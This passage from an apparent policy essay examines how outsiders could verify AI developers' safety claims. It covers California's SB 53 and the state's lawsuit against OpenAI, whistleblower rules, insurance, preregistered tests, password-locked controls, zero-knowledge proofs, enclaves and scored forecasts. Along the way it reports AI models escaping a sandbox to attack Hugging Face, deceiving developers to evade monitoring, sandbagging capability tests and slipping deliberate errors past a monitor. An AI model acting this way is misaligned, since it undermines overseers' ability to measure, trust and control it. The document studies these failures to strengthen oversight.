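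In August, a group of state attorneys general responded to the July attack on Hugging Face with a letter saying that OpenAI "may have violated" state and federal law, including consumer-protection law (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). California's SB 53 seems not to have required OpenAI to report the attack to the state. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law exempts the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

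The second reason is less clear from the statute. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. It exempts only evaluations designed to elicit such deception, whereas OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking. New York will require reports within 72 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days, but it uses the same definition of an incident, so the question would remain.

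California opened a formal investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month and sued the company on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state argues that this created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. As The Vanguard USA reports in *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, no court has tested the allegations.

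California's suit against OpenAI concerns what the company said about its safeguards and oversight, not a claim that a model lacked a capability. It could still affect such claims if the court decides that a general assurance of safety can be deceptive. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the disputed practices. That remedy grows with the developer's gain, unlike a $1 million fine. But it can't deter lying without a further penalty, because a developer that loses its profit only when caught still comes out ahead on average.

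The case also shows how hard it can be to obtain evidence. According to the complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the state is right, even an authority that can legally demand documents may have little chance of proving that a developer lied.

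The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over possible dangers to consumers. Observator News' *Investigaţie deschisă asupra OpenAI de procurorul general al Californiei*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, calls this the first formal US enforcement action to examine AI agents that act outside their limits. The EU sent requests for information in August 2026, the month the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Such inquiries do not imply wrongdoing, and none has yet produced a public finding that a developer falsely denied a dangerous capability.

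### Employees who know what the tests found

When a developer hides a bad result from the public, some of its own staff usually know about it. If 20 employees know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to 64%. In the example with a $600 million fine, the expected penalty would rise from about $110 million to $385 million, and lying would no longer be profitable. This calculation assumes that every report leads to proof and that employees decide independently. If one dismissal frightens the whole staff, they may all stay silent.

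SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true but doesn't have to prove it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report.

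AGORA's text limits the whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though an older California law protects other employees who report violations. The legislature removed contractors from the bill, even though developers use many contractors to test models. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

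SB 53 also protects disclosures only to particular recipients, including the state's Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and outside evaluators are not among them. Whatever the reason for OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October, an employee who wants to correct an evaluator's mistake would have firmer protection under this law by telling the Attorney General than by telling the evaluator. Adding approved evaluators to the list would protect the people who know most about a test when they talk to those best able to interpret it.

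California is trying to encourage such reports. In its notice of the September subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office asks anyone with information about similar incidents or risks to come forward. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of employees' reports under SB 53, but without naming the companies. Readers could therefore learn that staff had challenged several declarations but not know which ones to distrust.

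Whistleblowers mainly help against deliberate concealment. If everyone at a company sincerely believes that a weak test was adequate, nobody has anything to report.

### Liability and insurance

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, and the New York law states that it gives private citizens no right to sue. But both laws leave developers' other legal duties in place. Someone harmed with an AI model's help could still sue under ordinary law, and might use a misleading declaration as evidence that the developer was careless.

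Damages can be far larger than a $1 million fine, because they depend on the harm. A careless developer may have to pay them even if it believed what it published, so damages, unlike a penalty for lying, also give it a reason to improve its tests. The main obstacles are proving that a particular model contributed to the harm and collecting damages that exceed the company's assets.

Personal liability could affect managers who would barely be affected by a company fine. In a consumer-protection suit over ChatGPT, the Florida Department of Legal Affairs seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for harm to the state's residents. The claim is unproven and doesn't concern a capability threshold. But an executive who had to sign each negative declaration, and was personally liable for it, would have more reason to ask what evidence supported it.

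Compulsory insurance would give an outside insurer a financial reason to examine that evidence before anything went wrong. Suppose a developer must buy cover for $1 billion of damage. If the insurer puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, the cover costs about $1 million a year before expenses and profit. If it doubts the developer's tests and puts the chance at 1%, the price is about $10 million. Outsiders could therefore infer from a published premium how far a well-informed party with money at stake trusted the declaration. Insurers can often refuse to pay if a customer concealed an important fact, which would also discourage developers from hiding bad results.

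Insurers have no history of AI catastrophes from which to calculate these probabilities, so their early prices would be guesses. They would also have less reason to care about damage above the limit of their cover. An insurer that covers the first $1 billion of a $100 billion catastrophe would bear only 1% of the cost. The United States deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to buy insurance and to contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than their insurance covers. A pool of this kind would give AI developers a reason to scrutinise one another's declarations, though they might also agree to be lenient with each other.

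### Whether penalties would lead to vaguer reports and fewer tests

Penalties for false statements can also discourage companies from making true ones. A reader's comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies now have an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, for instance in interviews. This is plausible for voluntary statements. It is less of a problem in a system card, because SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments and their results, and leaving them out is a separate violation.

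Vague wording is harder to prevent. Suppose an honest developer thinks there is a 2% chance that a court will wrongly find a clear negative statement misleading. If the fine is $600 million, the clear statement has an expected cost of $12 million. The developer can avoid most of that cost by writing that it "saw no indication" of the capability, which commits it to very little. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith lowers the expected cost for honest developers, but it also makes deliberate falsehoods harder to punish.

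Regulators could instead specify what a declaration must contain, such as the score, the threshold and the results that would have changed the verdict, so that a vague declaration would also be a violation. New York's new oversight office can consider additional reporting requirements, so it could try this without a new law.

A developer might also test less, since it can't be accused of hiding a result it never obtained. SB 53 does little to prevent this, because it makes developers follow their own frameworks without prescribing any particular test. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that would require tests for biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. It would also make penalties grow with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors. The proposal is more credible because Anthropic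 would be subject to it, though a large developer can bear the cost of complying more easily than a smaller rival. Even with a duty to test, someone would have to check that the tests were sensitive enough to detect dangerous capabilities.

American companies that had reported a weakness in their controls were punished more often after a restatement than companies that had kept quiet, and a law on AI could easily repeat this. Anthropic disclosed that filters had been off for some contractors. If a regulator treated a disclosure like that as an admission of wrongdoing, the next company to find a similar fault would have a reason not to publish it. SB 53 ties the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation and doesn't mention whether the developer came forward, so an amendment reducing the penalty for prompt correction would be useful.

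## Tests whose results outsiders can verify

Auditors and prosecutors can do little about a false declaration unless they can establish what the developer tested and what it found. Developers could make this easier by committing to their tests in advance, running them on models whose abilities are known, attaching a proof to each score, or stating probabilities that can be checked against later events.

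### Committing to a test in advance

A developer registers its tests by publishing a dated plan before it knows the results. The plan would state the tests, the number of runs, how much effort staff will put into elicitation, and the scores that would rule a capability in or out. If the plan is sensitive, the developer can give the text to an auditor and publish only its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.

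Outsiders can later compare the plan with the system card to see whether the developer dropped a test or moved a threshold. They also know how many runs to expect, so the developer can't repeat a test and publish only the most reassuring run, unless it had already tried the test in private.

Medical researchers have registered trials for years. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which was registered before publication, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main measure. Only two of the 25 published later, all of which were registered, showed such a benefit. Twelve of those 25 showed a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so researchers might have claimed success in almost half of them if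 they could have chosen the main measure afterwards. Other things may have changed around 2000, so this comparison doesn't prove that registration caused the fall.

Registration can also make it harder to leave an unfavorable result unpublished. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* covers trials of new heart and diabetes drugs. Before this American law tightened the rules, researchers published 17 of the 25 trials that regulators considered negative or unclear. Afterwards, they published all seven such trials.

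A plan is of little use unless someone compares it with the report. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) did this for 389 trials and found that 130 had changed a main measure by publication. Those trials reported effects 16% larger on average than the others. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* cites a review of 27 studies in which the median rate of such discrepancies was 31%. AI developers publish far fewer reports than medical researchers do, so one organisation could check all of theirs.

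A developer can run an automated test privately in an afternoon and register it afterwards, which is much harder to do with a trial that takes years. To prevent the same problem in research that uses language models to analyse data, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register their method and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which they could not have experimented with. They tried 11 set-ups on two tasks where they knew the right answer, such as estimating how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI (presumably none). When a set-up produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. They then registered their own experiment. Of the seven set-ups that had produced false findings on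 the previous model, six did not produce one on the first eligible new model.

AI developers could similarly register their tests before they start training a model. This would probably protect readers less than it did in the experiment, because a prompt that gives one model too little help is likely to lower the next model's score as well, while a prompt that produces a false finding may depend on one model's quirks. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template that also requires researchers to disclose pilot tests and how many versions of a prompt they tried. Readers could then at least see whether a developer had searched harder for a good prompt in some tests than in others.

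Registration is uncommon in AI. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that the field's research venues don't require it. Anthropic took a step towards registration by publishing its 85% threshold for CoBench, but a full registration would also fix the number of attempts and the tools the model gets.

A test plan should set a minimum for elicitation effort. Developers should report any departure from the plan that raises the score, because it reveals more of what the model can do. This differs from medicine, where a researcher who gets a better result by departing from the plan deserves suspicion. Readers still have to trust that the test is good, because a developer can follow a plan that would miss most dangerous models.

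### Measuring what a test misses

Positive controls address this weakness because they show how often a test detects a capability that is known to be there. Building a model that can design weapons would be dangerous, so researchers mostly use controls with harmless skills. They often use password-locked models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers confirm the skill with the password, and the testers have to find it without one.

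*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the hidden performance further training could recover. On tasks that need long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it took a few hundred. When the demonstrations were often wrong, the models stayed below their full ability however many they saw. This is a concern for thresholds such as CB-2, because few people can demonstrate the work of a world-leading weapons specialist, and nobody can demonstrate a skill that exceeds every human's.

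Those results show how much performance testers can recover when they know that something is hidden. Real evaluators don't know whether anything is hidden, so the British AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a blind exercise, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they concealed what they could do by underperforming on some tests. A second team tried to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it had found one of them and misidentified all three of the other models as sandbagging. It then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training revealed the sandbagging model it had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

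Detecting one of the two sandbagging models gives an estimated sensitivity of 50%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say the exercise was too small to estimate detection rates. If specificity is 80%, a negative result counts as strong evidence when sensitivity is above 92%. To show that with 95% confidence, a developer would need to detect 36 out of 36 independent controls. Both sandbagging models in the exercise came from the same base model, so 36 controls of that kind would be weaker evidence than 36 independent ones.

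In the exercise, training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It also improved some of the harmless models, so it was a poor way to tell which ones were sandbagging. But a developer deciding whether a model is dangerous mainly needs to know its best performance, and can learn that without establishing whether the model was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training for now. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that deliberately underperforms without having been trained to, and they tested only tasks with clear right answers. Training on tasks other than those where the model was underperforming did not work.

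The choice of controls can make a test look better than it is. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that if a control's secret is easy to extract, a success owes more to the weak control than to the method. Results from one model also may not hold for another. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that detectors based on internal activity vary in performance between models and generalise poorly to new types of deception.

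Developers have begun to publish results of this kind. OpenAI admitted that its monitor caught fewer than 11% of GPT-6 Astra's deliberate errors, which was more informative about the monitor than an assurance would have been. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, that it has tested its arguments about alignment on models with deliberately introduced problems, though less extensively than it had intended.

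An outside body could make a detection rate credible by supplying the controls and mixing them with the real model, so that staff didn't know which was which and tried equally hard on all of them. Outsiders could then check the detection rate, but they would have to trust that the controls resemble a model that is dangerous in the way the threshold describes.

### Proving that a model produced a score

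Outsiders usually can't confirm that a published score is real. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results from public AI tests. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model and a test, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Different test set-ups, rather than dishonesty, could explain much of this, but readers often can't tell because the reports leave out basic settings.

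A zero-knowledge proof could show whether a particular model produced a particular answer. It lets someone check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the secret numbers that went into it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, apply this to AI tests. The developer runs its private model on a set of test questions and publishes the answers, a hash of the model's weights and a proof for each answer. Anyone can then check that a model with that hash gave those answers. A user who later doubts that the developer is still running the same model can challenge it to produce a proof for one reply.

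Making a proof takes far longer than checking one. The largest language model for which South and colleagues report proving times had 250,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Current models have billions. Proving one step took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte file, while checking the proof took 2.7 seconds. A language model needs one step for each token, or fragment of text, that it writes, so a 500-token answer would take about 16 days to prove unless the developer ran the proofs in parallel. The time and storage needed grow roughly in proportion to the number of calculations, and South and colleagues accept that their system isn't yet usable for frontier models. Systems designed for a single type of model may be faster than this general-purpose one.

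Trusted hardware requires much less computation. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, and can sign a statement of what ran there. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to let a developer and an auditor work together without trusting each other. The developer loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads encrypted test questions. The enclave runs the test, releases only the overall result, and signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test. The auditor never sees the model's weights, and the developer can't train the model on the questions because it never sees them. This would suit tests on biological weapons, where both the weights and the questions are sensitive.

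The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times as much as the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. (The paper's factor of 21.7 matches the cost of a standard processor without an enclave.) A test with 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $29 instead of $0.60. Any developer could afford that, but the test would take three days instead of 41 minutes. Memory is a harder limit, because the largest models need many graphics processors working together and the secure hardware Schnabl and colleagues considered did not support this. They expect secure graphics processors could reduce the cost difference to a factor of about five.

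Compression also lowered the score. The compressed model in the enclave got 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model on the graphics processor got 58.9%. Part of that gap arose because the enclave version could take in less text at once. A developer could therefore publish a genuine, signed score that understates what its model can do, which could hide a dangerous capability.

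Outsiders still have to trust the hardware's maker, which in the prototype was Amazon's cloud business, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would make a result harder to forge, but a single broken enclave could then leak the model or the questions. Another difficulty is that developers use helpful-only versions for biological tests, and the weights of these versions, and therefore their hashes, differ from those of the released model. Schnabl and colleagues' system can certify that a compressed model came from a given original, and they suggest extending this to further training. That could also link a helpful-only version to the released model.

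Anthropic has worked on part of this problem for its own security. On 19 October 2026, it reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It also began signing all internal traffic between its models and other systems, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. The company renamed the project from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it wants high assurance that nobody has tampered with its models' output and thinks it can get this in several ways. The roadmap does not describe a way for outsiders to check a published score, and its current goals include no date for a next step.

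South and colleagues write that a proof of a test result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Meta could have attached a valid proof to GPT-4 Turbo's score of 5% on buffer overflows, even though the model could do far better. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that tests generally can't yet rule out a given harmful capability. Proofs would rule out invented scores, but nobody has shown that these are common in system cards.

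### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

A developer that writes "below the threshold" takes little risk of being proved wrong, especially if it can later say the evidence was uncertain. It could instead publish a probability, such as a 5% chance that an outside team will show within 12 months that the model meets the CB-2 definition. Anyone could then compare the forecast with what happened.

The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and square it. The score is the average over all forecasts:

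**Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²**

Lower is better. Suppose developers release 20 models, and outsiders later show that two of them have a dangerous capability. One forecaster says 1% for every model. Another says 40% for four models, including the two dangerous ones, and 2% for the other 16. These are the results, with a third forecaster who always says 10% for comparison:

| Forecaster | Score if two models prove dangerous | Score if none does |
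|---|---|---|
| Always says 1% | 0.098 | 0.0001 |
| Always says 10% | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| Says 40% for four models, 2% for the rest | 0.052 | 0.032 |

The forecaster who could tell the models apart does almost twice as well as the one who always reassures if two models prove dangerous, but much worse if none does. Even if the 40% and 2% forecasts were exactly right, there would be a 9% chance that none of the 20 models proved dangerous.

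Luck matters much more when the events are rare. If each model has a 5% chance of proving dangerous and a developer always forecasts 1%, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 models will prove dangerous and count against the forecast. It would take 59 models to have a 95% chance that at least one does. Even in the long run, forecasting 1% when the truth is 5% worsens the average score by only 0.0016. Successive models from one company also tend to share strengths and blind spots in testing, so 20 forecasts about them carry less information than 20 independent ones.

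Developers could learn faster by also forecasting common events. They could state the chance that the next model will exceed a given score on a named test, or that outsiders will raise a published score by more than ten percentage points within six months. Many such forecasts would resolve each year. They would show whether a developer tends to underestimate its models, though they wouldn't directly test its judgement about novel weapons.

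Somebody also has to look for the capability after release. If nobody does, the developer that always forecasts 1% will appear to have been right every time. An outside team would need to put a fixed amount of effort into testing each model, without the developer influencing the outcome. The forecast would have to specify that amount of effort and what counts as success.

STREAM asks developers to predict how much a model's performance might improve in the three to six months after release and when a model in the same family might reach a threshold. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic already said in 2025 how long they expected a model just below a threshold to stay there. Such statements usually don't include a probability, though. In its roadmap, for example, Anthropic calls it "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate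 the work of top research teams. That statement won't have been wrong even if this hasn't happened by 2028. If Anthropic had written "30% by June 2027", readers could score the forecast.

### Which errors each method would catch

| Why a dangerous model was reported as safe | What would help |
|---|---|
| The developer published only its most reassuring runs, or moved a threshold after seeing the scores | Registration |
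| Testers didn't bring out the model's best performance, or the model hid it | Positive controls |
| The developer misstated a score or tested a different model | Zero-knowledge proofs or trusted hardware |
| Staff explained away a worrying result | Registration of the decision rule, and scored forecasts over several years |
| The test tasks didn't capture the real threat | Scored forecasts, if someone later demonstrates the real capability |
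| The threat model left out the threat | None of them |
| Nobody yet knew how to bring out the capability | None of them before release |

The methods work better together. A developer that measured its test's sensitivity on 36 controls could still invent the result, unless it had registered the exercise and run it in an enclave. Registration and enclaves are of little use without controls, because they can show that a developer ran a test exactly as planned even if the test could not detect the capability.

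Nobody can register a test, build a control or pose a forecasting question for a threat that hasn't been listed. The early forms of the Biological Weapons Convention had the same gap. AI developers could narrow the gap in their testing by publishing their threat models beforehand and inviting outsiders to propose additions.
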